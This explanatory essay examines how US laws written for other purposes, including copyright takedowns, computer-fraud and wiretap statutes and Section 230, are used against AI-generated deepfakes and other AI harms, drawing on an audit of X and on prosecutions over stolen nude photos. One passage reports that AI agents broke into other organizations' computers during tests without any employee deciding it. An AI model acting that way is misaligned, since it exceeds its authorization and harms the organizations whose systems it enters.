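# Controlling AI harms with laws written for other purposes

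## How a law made for one purpose comes to control another harm

In October 1931 a federal jury in Chicago found Al Capone guilty on five counts of tax evasion. Capone had run the city's dominant criminal organization through the 1920s and made a fortune from liquor, which the National Prohibition Act outlawed, but no court ever convicted him under that Act, as Marose (2011) recounts in *The Taxman Cometh* for the US National Archives. The decisive evidence was a set of cash receipts from a gambling operation, which tax investigators linked to him. Prosecutors charged that he owed more than $200,000 in tax on the profits, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

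*Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005) points out that most of the country knew about Capone's breweries, bribes and murders, but prosecutors would have struggled to prove them in court. The tax case was far easier because the government had to show only that Capone had income and had deliberately paid no tax on it, not that he had sold any whiskey. Capone reportedly objected that "the government can't collect legal taxes from illegal money." The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument in May 1927, when it ruled against Manley Sullivan, a bootlegger who claimed that the right against self-incrimination excused him from filing a return. The Mob Museum describes that ruling as the opening of a new front against organized crime. Two of Capone's associates pleaded guilty to tax evasion in 1928, and a jury convicted his brother Ralph before the government prosecuted Al.

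Income tax exists to raise revenue, but prosecutors used it against Capone as an *incidental hook*, a law made for one purpose that people use to control a different harm. Any such law has a *trigger element*, the fact that someone must prove before the law applies. For tax evasion, that fact is tax owed and deliberately not paid, so the charge would have failed if Capone had filed honest returns, whatever else he had done. The 1927 ruling was an *extension*, which means applying an existing law to a new case. A court can extend a law by ruling, an agency by interpretation and a legislature by amendment. The National Prohibition Act was the *purpose-built rule*, a law written for the harm itself. It was in force the whole time but did nothing to Capone, which shows that a new statute written for a harm may still fail to control it.

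Much of the law that now restrains harmful uses of artificial intelligence was made for other purposes. Victims of fake nude pictures have used copyright law, prosecutors have used hacking statutes, and people whom a chatbot falsely accused of crimes have used libel law. Legislatures wrote most of these laws, and courts shaped the rest, before software could produce a convincing photograph, voice or news story on request.

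### The laws people borrow, and why

People often borrow a law because nobody has written one for the harm at hand. Doxing, for example, is posting someone's home address or similar details so that strangers will harass them. A federal statute penalizes it when the target is one of certain federal officials, but *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, still listed doxing among the acts Congress might want to make a crime. For an ordinary victim, a prosecutor has to look for another law that fits, such as the federal cyberstalking statute.

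Computer-fraud law began as a rule written for a specific purpose. By many accounts, its history starts with *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager accidentally gains access to the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal. In 1984, Congress passed a narrow statute covering national-security and financial information and government computers. It rewrote the statute in 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and has repeatedly widened it, so it now covers practically any device with an internet connection. The law depends on unauthorized access, meaning the defendant must have entered a computer "without authorization" or gone beyond the access they had.

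In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court called the test for unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given part of it. Someone who is allowed to open a file commits no crime under the Act by opening it for a bad reason. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a public web page has no gate, although Berris notes that some trial judges have read the Act more loosely. Where nobody got past a gate, prosecutors can turn to the wire fraud statute, another law written for a different purpose, which requires a scheme to defraud that uses interstate communications but does not require a break-in.

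U.S. wiretap law dates from 1968, when it covered telephone calls and spoken conversation. Congress amended it in 1986 to cover electronic communications such as email. The U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2011) defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. It also prohibits disclosing those contents while knowing, or having reason to know, that they came from an illegal interception. People whose private conversations have ended up in public turn to this ban on disclosure. The law applies only if someone captured a real communication.

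In other cases the victim already has a law to use, but a borrowed one offers a better remedy. The standard example is copyright, since few privacy laws give a private person a remedy as quick. Copyright gives the creator of a work, including whoever takes a photograph, control over copies of it. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can send an online service a *DMCA notice*, a demand that it remove material. A service that hosts the material need not comply, but if it fails to act "expeditiously" it risks losing its protection from damages for its users' infringement, so large sites generally do comply. The sender needs no lawyer and no copyright registration, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, and no judge has to approve the demand. The person who posted the material can answer with a counter-notice, and the service then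 restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender has gone to court. Copyright law also lets the owner get a subpoena from a court clerk that compels the service to identify an anonymous poster.

The trigger element is ownership of the copyright, which under the Copyright Office's guidance depends on who "pushed the button." A woman whose former partner posts a nude picture of her can send a takedown notice if she took it herself, but generally not if the partner took it, even though the injury to her is the same.

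Borrowing a law can also make it possible to reach a party that other laws, such as defamation law, don't reach. Online, that party is usually the platform. Defamation, called libel when it is written, is a claim against someone who publishes a false statement of fact that damages another person's reputation. The claimant ordinarily has to show that the publisher was at least careless about the truth, so the trigger elements include a publisher and a culpable state of mind. But the author of an online libel may be anonymous or unable to pay damages, and a federal statute, *Section 230*, protects the service that carried it.

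In 1996, Congress passed Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." For example, according to *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, a person who defames somebody on Facebook is responsible, and Facebook's owner, Meta, is not. The protection applies only if someone else supplied the content. Holmes's *Section 230*, another Congressional Research Service overview, explains that a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content, and that a service remains liable for what it develops itself. In March 2026, according to Eric Goldman's blog (2026), a court refused Meta the defense because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording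 of advertisements, though the case later failed on a different ground.

Section 230 also has exceptions, which explain much of the borrowing. It does not limit federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims over sex trafficking. A person who sues a website under a state privacy statute over a photo that a user posted is likely to lose early to a Section 230 defense, but the website cannot use that defense against a copyright claim by the photo's owner. The defense's main practical benefit is to end a lawsuit before the expensive stages, so its value depends partly on procedure. In *California v. Meta*, in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company that loses a Section 230 argument in the trial court cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host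 User Speech*, objects that services large and small will now find it harder to get out of such suits early.

### What the First Amendment allows

The US Constitution restricts laws about speech more than constitutional law does in Europe, Britain and Australia. The First Amendment protects pictures, recordings and video as well as words. When a law singles out speech because of its content, courts presume it invalid unless the government can show that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn to do so. A few kinds of speech are not protected, including fraud, obscenity, true threats, incitement to imminent lawless action and sexual images made with real children. Speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Defamation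 is unprotected only within limits. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

A state that wants to ban *deepfakes*, realistic synthetic images, video or audio of real people, has to tie the ban to fraud, obscenity, defamation or another recognized category of unprotected speech, or else defend it under the strictest test that American courts apply. This gives lawyers another reason to prefer an old law such as copyright, which has already faced a free speech challenge. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court treated fair use, and the rule that nobody can own an idea, as protections for speech already built into copyright law. But a court that stretches an old law far from its original purpose to cover a new kind of expression invites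 the same constitutional objection that a new statute would have met.

### How AI output misses a trigger element

The trigger element in a borrowed law is often a by-product of how people used to cause the harm. Somebody had to take a nude photograph before anyone could publish it, and publishing a private one usually involved theft or a breach of confidence. Those acts had little to do with why publication hurt, but they occurred reliably enough for lawyers to build a case on them. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, can cause the same injury without them in at least five ways.

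One difficulty is that AI-generated images and sound may not record any real event. The clearest example is the law against child sexual abuse images, which rested heavily on the abuse of the child in the picture and now has to deal with pictures made without photographing a child. Similarly, a cloned voice can say words its owner never spoke, so the singer or actor has no recording to assert rights in. Regulators also had to decide whether a 1991 statute on robocalls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" applied to cloned voices.

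Computer-fraud law has sent people to prison for taking private pictures from victims' accounts. But a classmate who feeds a picture from someone's public profile into an undressing app has not broken into an account or intercepted a message, and on the Ninth Circuit's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a public page has no access barrier to bypass. The result is still a *non-consensual intimate image*, meaning a nude or sexual image of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. It may be just as humiliating as a stolen picture.

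Some laws depend on a human author, which AI output can lack. When a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, no user wrote the sentence. This is a problem for the claimant, who needs a publisher with a culpable state of mind, and for the company, since Section 230 protects it only if somebody else supplied the content. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, has published the argument that this protection must fail where the falsehood did not exist until the chatbot produced it. But a data-privacy lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025) expected courts to keep extending the protection as far as they could. American copyright law also requires a human author, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be one.

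A law that depends on a person's intent can be hard to apply to an act that no person intended. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* begins its list of crimes with the word "Whoever," and most of those crimes depend on what that person knew or meant to do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. It appears that no employee had decided on a break-in. Days later, the Ninth Circuit considered a shopping assistant built by the AI company Perplexity, which Amazon wanted off its site. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, the court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Someone else therefore has to be the "whoever," and when an agent acts on a loose instruction, it can be hard to say whether that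 is the user, the developer or nobody.

An AI system can take most of the value of a work without copying anything that copyright protects. Copyright covers the expression in a program or text, but not its ideas or functions. A coding agent can study a program and write another that does the same job with different code, and the current disputes over rewritten open-source software are mainly about this. A company can also train its own model on the answers of a competitor's model, and the competitor may hold no copyright in those answers because no human wrote them.

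## Copyright notices against intimate images

An adult who finds a nude picture of herself on a website usually wants it removed before she wants anyone punished. Until May 2026, no U.S. federal law required the website to remove it at her request, so for more than ten years the main legal tool for getting such pictures removed was the DMCA notice.

### Sending a notice

Section 512 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure. A website that wants protection must first appoint an agent to receive complaints and register that agent with the Copyright Office. The copyright owner, or someone acting for her, then sends the agent a signed notice that identifies the photograph, gives the location of the copy, and includes the sender's contact details. The sender must state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorized the use. She must also state that the notice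 is accurate and that she is entitled to act for the copyright owner, but only the second of these statements is made under penalty of perjury.

If an incomplete notice identifies the photograph, the copy and the sender but leaves out the sworn statement, the service still has to contact the sender promptly or help her complete the notice in some other way. If it does nothing, a court may treat the incomplete notice as evidence that the service knew about the infringement.

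The Act sets no fixed deadline for removing a picture once a complete notice arrives, though the U.S. Copyright Office expects large services to act faster than small ones. A service that removes a picture in good faith isn't liable to the person who posted it, even if a court later finds no infringement, as long as the service tells that person about the removal and respects any counter-notice. A service therefore risks very little by removing a picture mistakenly, but may be sued if it mistakenly refuses. Services must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, so someone can lose an account after a handful of notices.

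The cost of refusing a notice is harder to estimate, because a service that loses its protection is liable only if the owner sues and wins. Levendowski (2014) points out in *Using Copyright to Combat Revenge Porn* that a court can award up to $150,000 for willful infringement. But the owner of a US work must register it before suing, and she can generally claim such damages only if she registered before the infringement began. Hardly anyone registers private nude photographs. A lone victim is therefore a small threat to a large platform, but her notice arrives through the same channel as notices from film studios and record companies, and the platform has little reason to handle it differently.

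If the person who posted the picture wants it restored, his counter-notice must give his name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court and state, under penalty of perjury, that he believes the removal was a mistake. Someone who anonymously posted a former partner's picture has good reason not to sign that. If he does sign, his former partner will have to sue to keep the picture down, and she will need a registered copyright to do so.

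The penalty for false claims is mostly civil. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright must pay the damages and legal fees of those injured by the removal. An honest mistake does not make the sender liable, and the injured person has to find the sender and sue.

### Why victims turned to copyright

Amanda Levendowski was a law student at New York University when she argued for using this procedure against what people then called revenge porn. She found the alternatives inadequate. Harassment laws generally require the harasser to communicate with the victim. Stalking laws require repeated conduct, but a single upload can cause all the harm. Privacy claims depend on a reasonable expectation of privacy, which a court might not find if the woman had sent the picture to someone. Even a successful claim would reach only the uploader, because Section 230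 protected the website. Levendowski also feared that new criminal laws would either restrict legitimate speech or, if drafted narrowly, leave out many victims. Copyright law was already federal and included a removal procedure, and Section 230 did not block copyright claims.

Levendowski's argument depends on the victim owning the copyright, and for this she relied on a survey of 864 victims in which more than 80% of the images were selfies. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American advocacy group for victims, had published the figure in September 2013 to criticize a California bill. The bill covered only pictures taken by the person who spread them, so the group estimated that it would fail up to 80% of victims, including most of those whom copyright could help.

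The survey figure comes from an advocacy group's press release, and nothing suggests that the 864 victims were a representative sample. Levendowski's footnotes also give rougher estimates from a radio program. Hackers had obtained about 40% of the pictures, about 12% had been edited or manipulated, and about 10% of victims had not known they were being filmed. These estimates do not contradict the survey, since a hacked picture may well be a selfie. But a woman who was secretly filmed owns no copyright in the film, and a woman whose face was pasted onto another body is in a similar position. In 2013 such edited pictures were a small share of the problem.

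Someone who receives a nude photograph owns that copy, but the right to reproduce it or display it publicly stays with whoever took it, just as an author who sends a manuscript to a publisher keeps the copyright. Some website operators misunderstood this, or pretended to. Hunter Moore ran IsAnyoneUp, a site that published nude photographs with the victims' names and social media accounts and drew more than 500 million page views. He maintained that a woman who sends someone a nude picture has made a gift of it, so the recipient owns it. He made a stronger practical point when he said it would cost a victim $50,000 to get him into court.

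A victim who did not take the picture can try to acquire the copyright. Without My Consent's *Take Down*, a guide for victims, advises her to ask the photographer for a written assignment and provides a form. An abusive former partner is unlikely to sign one just because she asks, but he may sign to settle a lawsuit, and the guide includes a model clause that transfers every nude image he made of her. The law firm K&L Gates also used copyright in a project to represent victims, although Warr (2015), in *Using copyright to fight revenge porn*, judged copyright "an imperfect solution" at best.

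One of the procedure's worst flaws is that it can expose the person it is meant to help. The statute requires only enough information to reach her, but a website's form may require her full name and street address, and the website may forward the whole notice to the person who posted the picture. Without My Consent suggests giving a post office box or having somebody else send the notice. That helps with a former partner who already knows her name, but less with strangers. Levendowski warned that sites built to humiliate people might publish a new post about anyone who complained, or urge users to spread the picture further. She found that commercial pornography sites, which regularly handle piracy complaints, usually complied quickly, while sites on foreign servers might ignore a notice. She also reported a suspicion that the operator of one revenge site was himself the "takedown lawyer"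 to whom he referred victims for a $250 fee.

Techdirt's 2014 blog post *Since Copyright Is So Handy For Censorship, It's Tempting To Use It* raises an objection of principle. It questions what removing nude pictures has to do with encouraging people to create new works, the purpose of American copyright. The post quotes Matt Schruers, who compared the trend to immigration. In his comparison, people with other grievances move into copyright for its better remedies, and describe their injuries as infringement to get in. Techdirt adds that copyright also attracts anyone who wants something suppressed, because it resists free speech objections.

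Levendowski had a partial answer. Copyright includes the right not to publish, and the Supreme Court has accepted that an author may hoard everything he writes, as J.D. Salinger did with some of his stories. She argued that victims would never have shared their pictures without expecting to control who saw them, so protecting that control encourages creation. This is a sound reading of the statute but a stretch as an account of why people take nude selfies, because they rely on trust in the recipient and few of them are thinking about copyright.

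McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, define such abuse as the non-consensual creation or distribution of private sexual images, and argue that the law should treat it as a form of sexual violence. They criticize the way the law names these harms, especially the phrase "revenge porn", which draws attention to the perpetrator's motive and away from the injury. They also argue that piecemeal laws fail because they rest on a misunderstanding of the problem. Copyright is open to the same criticism, probably more so. A DMCA notice describes the woman as the owner of a work and the abuse as unauthorized copying. It does not record that she did not consent to being seen naked, and if someone else took the picture, her lack of consent is irrelevant to the copyright claim.

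In *Using IP rights to protect human rights*, O'Connell and Bakina (2020) examine the legal routes by which a victim can force a website to remove a private sexual image, including privacy law and copyright notices. They conclude that this piecemeal approach is insufficient and that victims need a more cohesive system to protect their right to private and family life. They thus accept much of McGlynn and Rackley's complaint, but their conclusion leaves a victim free to use copyright until a better system exists. Victims in Europe also have somewhat less need of copyright. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host's protection from liability depended on removing illegal material of any kind once the host knew about it, so a breach of privacy could put the same sort of pressure on a host as a breach of copyright.

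### The audit of X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how much difference copyright makes. The researchers tested how X, formerly Twitter, would treat the same nude picture under two different complaints. Because they could not ethically use pictures of real victims, they had an AI model generate five images of women who did not exist, each nude from the waist up with her face showing. They used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person.

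They then opened ten new accounts on X. Each account posted all five pictures, with hashtags such as "#porn" and no other text, for a total of 50 posts. The researchers waited at least ten days to give X time to find the pictures itself. Then they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. A week later they reported the other 25 through its copyright form. They filed a separate report for every post and monitored each post for 21 days.

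The researchers sent the complaints from five more accounts, one for each invented woman. The nudity report was short: "This is a photo of me. I do not consent to it being posted." The copyright form required more, including a job, a street address and a link to the original picture. The researchers gave the women ordinary jobs, such as student or administrative assistant, generated American addresses at random, and linked to a copy of the image as the original. When they tried a brief copyright message in a trial run, X left the picture up and asked for more information, as services are expected to do under section 512 when a notice is incomplete. They then wrote a longer notice stating that the sender owned the copyright, acknowledging the penalty for knowing misrepresentation, and affirming under penalty of perjury that she had authority to act.

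X removed all 25 pictures reported under copyright within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average and about 13 at the fastest. It also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them and emailed each one a full copy of the complaint, including the name and address on it. In three weeks, X removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, and it did not warn or penalize the accounts that had posted them. X's policy at the time banned sexual deepfakes and called for the immediate, permanent suspension of anyone who originally posted them.

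The ownership claims were almost certainly false. The women were fictional, and American copyright law requires a human author, so a picture that a model generates from a prompt generally belongs to nobody. In their discussion of ethics, Li and colleagues compare their notices to earlier audits that broke platform rules, and they calculate that 25 notices add about 0.017% to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year. They do not discuss who, if anyone, owned the pictures.

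The false claims make the result more informative. Whoever or whatever processed the notices at X either missed that the claimants were imaginary or did not check. Section 512 gave X no reason to check, since it protects a good-faith removal whether or not the claim behind it is sound. There was probably no copyright in these pictures to infringe, in which case X faced no copyright liability for them. It responded to a document in the form that normally signals liability. Qiwei Li, the lead author, draws a similar conclusion in an interview for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026): "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies."

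The nudity reports may have failed for another reason. The paper lists an official ID among the requirements of X's nudity form, but does not explain how the researchers dealt with this for invented women, who have no ID. If X discarded the reports as incomplete, the 0% removal rate overstates its indifference to real victims. However, X did not ask for an ID, although it had asked for more information when the trial copyright notice was too short.

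The 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions, because X removed all the pictures of any one woman within minutes of each other, which suggests that it handled them in batches. The study covers one platform in 2024, before federal law required removal within 48 hours of a valid request. The accounts were new and the posts averaged about eight views each, so the audit cannot show how X would treat a picture that was spreading quickly. All five invented women were young and white. Given these limits, the true removal rates could differ considerably from 100% and 0%, but the limits do not plausibly explain a gap that wide.

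A system that accepts a false claim from an invented victim will also accept one from somebody who wants to silence a critic. False claims can also be accidental. Subscription-site performers now hire companies that use software to find pirated copies and send notices in bulk. Red Hot Cyber describes how one such company, acting for a model, disputed 68 links, and an article about virtual therapists on Instagram disappeared from Google as a result. The penalty for misrepresentation does little to prevent these mistakes, because it applies only to people who know their claim is false.

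### Who owns a deepfake

Real victims of deepfakes are still directed to the copyright form. 404 Media published YouTube's reply to a woman who had complained about AI-generated explicit videos of her. The reply was mostly links, one to the harassment policy and another to the copyright complaint form, which she could use if she believed she held the copyright. Whether she did depends on which part of the deepfake she claims. A face-swapped video usually combines a photograph of the victim with an existing pornographic video, and the result is a new work that may or may not have an owner.

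A woman shown in a sexual deepfake has her best chance of a copyright claim in the photograph it was made from. If she took the photograph herself, she owns the copyright and can argue that the deepfake copies or adapts her work. Her argument is stronger the more of the photograph remains. An app that "undresses" a selfie may keep her face, pose and background, which gives her a substantial claim. But software trained on hundreds of pictures of her may reproduce no recognizable part of any one of them, and copyright does not protect a face.

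Many of the pictures that deepfake makers use are not selfies, so the victim often doesn't own the copyright. A school portrait or wedding picture normally belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer, and a friend's holiday snapshot belongs to the friend. O'Connell and Bakina cite the case of the model Gigi Hadid, whom a photo agency sued in 2019 for posting a paparazzi picture of herself. She won, but only because the agency had not registered its copyright in time. A victim can ask a sympathetic photographer to assign the copyright or send the notice for her, but some pictures have no copyright holder. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found tens of thousands of AI-generated intimate images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. If the maker of such an image started from an official portrait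 by a government photographer, nobody holds copyright in the portrait, because American law gives none to works of federal employees.

The pornographic video used to make a deepfake usually belongs to the company that produced it. The company could have the deepfake removed, since a face swap copies nearly all of the original footage, but it has no duty to the woman whose face was added. The performer whose body appears in the video usually has no claim either. The actress Cindy Lee Garcia argued that she held copyright in her brief performance in a film, and in 2014 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed and made Google take the film down. The full court reversed that decision in 2015. A woman whose face was swapped into a video has an even weaker case than Garcia did, because she gave no performance.

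The finished deepfake may have no copyright if a machine did the creative work, in which case its maker has nothing to assign to the victim. If he edited it by hand, he, rather than the victim, might own the copyright in whatever he added. She could then demand that he assign it to her as part of a settlement, as Without My Consent recommends for photographs, but she would first have to find him and have some other claim to settle.

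Some scholars have proposed extending copyright to treat the person in an intimate picture as its joint author. *Delivering (up) a copyright-based remedy for revenge porn* (Lee, 2019) discusses such proposals as a response to the gap between victims who took their own pictures and victims who did not. They would help a woman who posed for a partner's camera, because she arguably contributed to the picture, but not the victim of a deepfake, because joint authors have to collaborate and she took no part in making it. Extending copyright to her would mean giving her rights in a work because it depicts her, and that would be a likeness right with little connection to authorship.

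A deepfake victim cannot honestly sign a DMCA notice unless she can show that the image copies a photograph she owns. The audit of X suggests that if she signed one anyway, X might well remove the image. But she would be swearing to a falsehood, and the person who abused her could sue her for it.

### Notices to search engines

When a website ignores a complaint, a victim who owns the picture's copyright can try to make it harder to find. Section 512 applies to search engines as well as hosts, so the victim can send Google a notice about a link to the picture. Anyone who has the address can still open the page, and Without My Consent compares removing the link to destroying a library's index card for a book that stays on the shelf.

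Sites that specialize in deepfake pornography have little interest in satisfying complainants, so complaints to search engines matter a great deal. MrDeepfakes, long the best known of these sites, rose after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, according to research that *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reviews. Copyright owners have sent Google notices against deepfake sites, but a notice removes only the addresses it lists from the search results. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When she searched for a name with the word "deepfake", a deepfake pornography site appeared on the first page 99.69% of the time, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports. Her searches show how easy these sites remained to find, though she did not measure the effect of copyright notices.

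Google now lets a person ask it to remove sexual images of her, real or fake, from search results without making a copyright claim. It mentions the DMCA only as an option for people whose own work somebody has infringed. For a deepfake victim, Google's form is better than a DMCA notice because it has no requirement that she cannot meet. But removal is only company policy, and the audit of X found that a company can have a policy against such images and not act on reports.

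Whichever route she takes, the victim has to do most of the work herself. Li told Hindi that survivors must search for the abusive material, document it, report it, and start again when it appears on another website. One report may not be enough even on a single website. In trial runs, the Michigan researchers posted the same picture twice from one account and reported one of the posts. X removed that post and left the other up.

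## Hacking and wiretap charges over private images

Hunter Moore, who ran IsAnyoneUp, published nude photographs of people without their consent. No federal law made that a crime at the time. Section 230 had also protected him from legal threats over pictures that users sent in, according to The Daily Dot's report of his sentence. Prosecutors were able to charge him because he had paid a man to steal more pictures, and he went to prison.

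### The case against Hunter Moore

FBI agents arrested Moore and the alleged hacker, Charles Evens, in January 2014. *Two California Men Arrested For Email Hacking Scheme That Yielded Nude Photos*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles, lists 15 counts: one of conspiracy, seven of unauthorized access to a protected computer and seven of aggravated identity theft. A year later Moore pleaded guilty to one count of unauthorized access for private financial gain and one of aggravated identity theft. The Justice Department dropped the other 13, according to SiliconANGLE's *Revenge porn site operator Hunter Moore gets 30 months for hacking* (2015).

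The plea agreement describes one transaction in detail. In late 2011 Moore emailed Evens that he wanted as many nude pictures from hacked accounts as possible. Evens broke into a victim's email account and sent Moore nude pictures from it, and Moore paid him $145.70 through PayPal. One of the pictures appeared on the site on December 29. Evens admitted breaking into accounts belonging to hundreds of people.

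Judge Dolly Gee called the conduct "particularly reprehensible" and sentenced Moore to 30 months in prison and a $2,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Operator of 'Revenge Porn' Website Sentenced to 2½ Years in Federal Prison*. Evens got 25 months. Aggravated identity theft carries a mandatory two-year sentence, which a defendant serves after any other sentence in the case, so the hacking accounted for six months of Moore's sentence and one month of Evens's.

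Moore also admitted in court that other people had submitted pictures for revenge, without the subjects' permission, but none of the charges were based on those pictures. Evens's victims had a federal case, but women on the same site whose former boyfriends had sent in their pictures did not.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Act's main offense against snooping requires that the defendant intentionally gained unauthorized access and obtained information by doing so. Nudity, consent and publication are not elements of the offense, so the same charge would apply to someone who stole tax returns this way.

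The prosecutions over the 2014 celebrity photo thefts followed from that definition. That September, nude photographs of many female celebrities spread online, and the FBI's investigation led to five convictions. Ryan Collins of Pennsylvania sent emails that appeared to come from Apple or Google and used the passwords victims sent back to get into at least 50 iCloud accounts and 72 Gmail accounts. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, though the U.S. Attorney's Office acknowledged in *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced Today to 18 Months in Federal Prison* that investigators had no evidence that he leaked or shared anything.

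Prosecutors said much the same of Edward Majerczyk, who got nine months for breaking into more than 300 accounts. The judge still ordered him to pay $5,700 to one victim whose photographs had appeared online, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Illinois Man Who Illegally Accessed Email Belonging to More Than 300 People*. CyberScoop's *Fourth man receives prison sentence in 'Celebgate' photo leak* reports that Emilio Herrera got 16 months for breaking into more than 550 accounts and George Garofano got eight months for about 240. Garofano had also traded stolen passwords and pictures with other people.

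The longest sentence, 34 months, went to Christopher Brannan, a former teacher who worked out the answers to victims' security questions from their Facebook pages. He had a little over 200 victims, far fewer than Herrera. But the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former High School Teacher Sentenced for "Celebgate" Hacking* shows that his conviction, unlike the others, included aggravated identity theft, which carries a mandatory two-year sentence. None of the five convictions was for putting the pictures online, which most of the victims presumably minded most.

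In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a bad reason does not make permitted access a crime. The defendant, a Georgia police sergeant, took money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was entitled to use for his work. The government argued that he exceeded his authorized access because this purpose was forbidden. He won by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's page for the case.

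In her majority opinion, Justice Barrett warned that the government's reading would make criminals of many ordinary people, such as an employee who sends a personal email from a work computer against company policy. Justice Thomas, dissenting, relied on ordinary property law, under which permission to use something is usually limited to a particular purpose. For example, a valet may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride.

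The ruling matters most for intimate pictures when the culprit is a partner. Suppose a woman lets her boyfriend use her laptop, and he copies nude photographs from a folder he is free to open, intending to post them. He might well have committed a crime under Thomas's approach, but not under the majority's, at least under this Act. If he gets around a lock on the folder, he has exceeded his access. If he logs in with an old password after she has told him to stay out, a court would probably treat him like any outside hacker.

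### The Wiretap Act and the Hulk Hogan tape

The federal Wiretap Act makes interception a crime only if it is intentional. Under the definition in Open Casebook's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act*, spoken words count as a protected oral communication only if the speaker expected that nobody was intercepting them and the circumstances justified that expectation. Copying old email out of an account generally falls outside the Act because federal appeals courts have read "intercept" to mean capturing an electronic message in transit. That probably explains why Moore faced no wiretap charge.

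Under the Act's consent exception, anyone who takes part in a conversation may record it, or let somebody else record it, without telling the other people. The exception does not apply if the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). In 2022 the Ninth Circuit reversed a jury's verdict under this provision against activists who had secretly recorded Planned Parenthood staff, but left other damages against them in place.

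The outcome of a case can depend on which side must prove whether an exception applies. In *United States v. Burke* (2025), a federal case in the Middle District of Florida, the government argued that it only had to prove that Timothy Burke, a journalist, had intentionally acquired a communication with a device. Under that theory, Burke would have to raise any exception as a defense. The judge saw "significant First Amendment concerns" in the theory and granted a motion to dismiss.

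State wiretap laws can be stricter. Florida generally requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, and Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, used that law for one of his claims against the gossip site Gawker. In 2006 or 2007, a camera he didn't know about recorded him having sex. An anonymous source sent Gawker the 30-minute video in 2012, and Gawker posted an edited clip of one minute and 41 seconds.

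The wiretap claim depended on the clip's audio, because a silent film of the same scene would have contained no oral communication, even though it would have humiliated Bollea just as much. Harder, Bollea's lawyer, points out in *Privacy, the First Amendment and Hulk Hogan's $140.1 million jury verdict* that the clip had about a minute and a half of bedroom conversation from before and after the sex, and some ten seconds of explicit footage.

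Gawker could be liable under the Florida statute even though it had not made the recording. According to JD Supra, Bollea had to prove that Gawker disclosed an oral communication, that he had reasonably expected privacy in it, and that Gawker knew or had reason to know that someone had recorded it without his knowledge or consent. Gawker relied on the First Amendment. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court had protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call, because he had taken no part in the interception and the call concerned a public matter. The Florida Second District Court of Appeal relied on *Bartnicki* when it lifted an order against the clip in *Gawker Media, LLC v. Bollea* (2014). It held that the affair and the tape were matters of public concern because Bollea had talked so freely about his sex life.

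The jury disagreed two years later and awarded Bollea $140.1 million: $55 million for economic loss, $60 million for emotional distress and $25.1 million in punitive damages. He had also sued for invasion of privacy, misuse of his likeness and intentional infliction of emotional distress, and the award was not divided by claim, so the amount owed for the wiretap claim is unknown. Gawker Media argued in its *Defendants' Motion for a New Trial* (2016) that the total was about eight times the largest Florida jury award against a media defendant over a publication. It then settled for $31 million and dropped its appeal, as DW reported in *Hulk Hogan receives $31 million in sex tape settlement with Gawker* (2016), so no higher court decided whether a wiretap verdict over that clip could survive *Bartnicki*.

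Bollea had also tried to use copyright law to get the clip taken down. His friend Todd Clem transferred the copyright in the tape to him, but a federal judge refused to order its removal in December 2012, according to IP Intelligence Report's *Sex, Lies and the First Amendment, But No Copyright*.

### Why a synthetic image or voice escapes both laws

A man who saves a clothed photograph from a woman's public profile and runs it through an undressing app does access a computer, the server that holds her profile. But the page is open to everyone, and he obtains only the photograph she chose to publish. The app creates the nude image, which was never on any of her computers.

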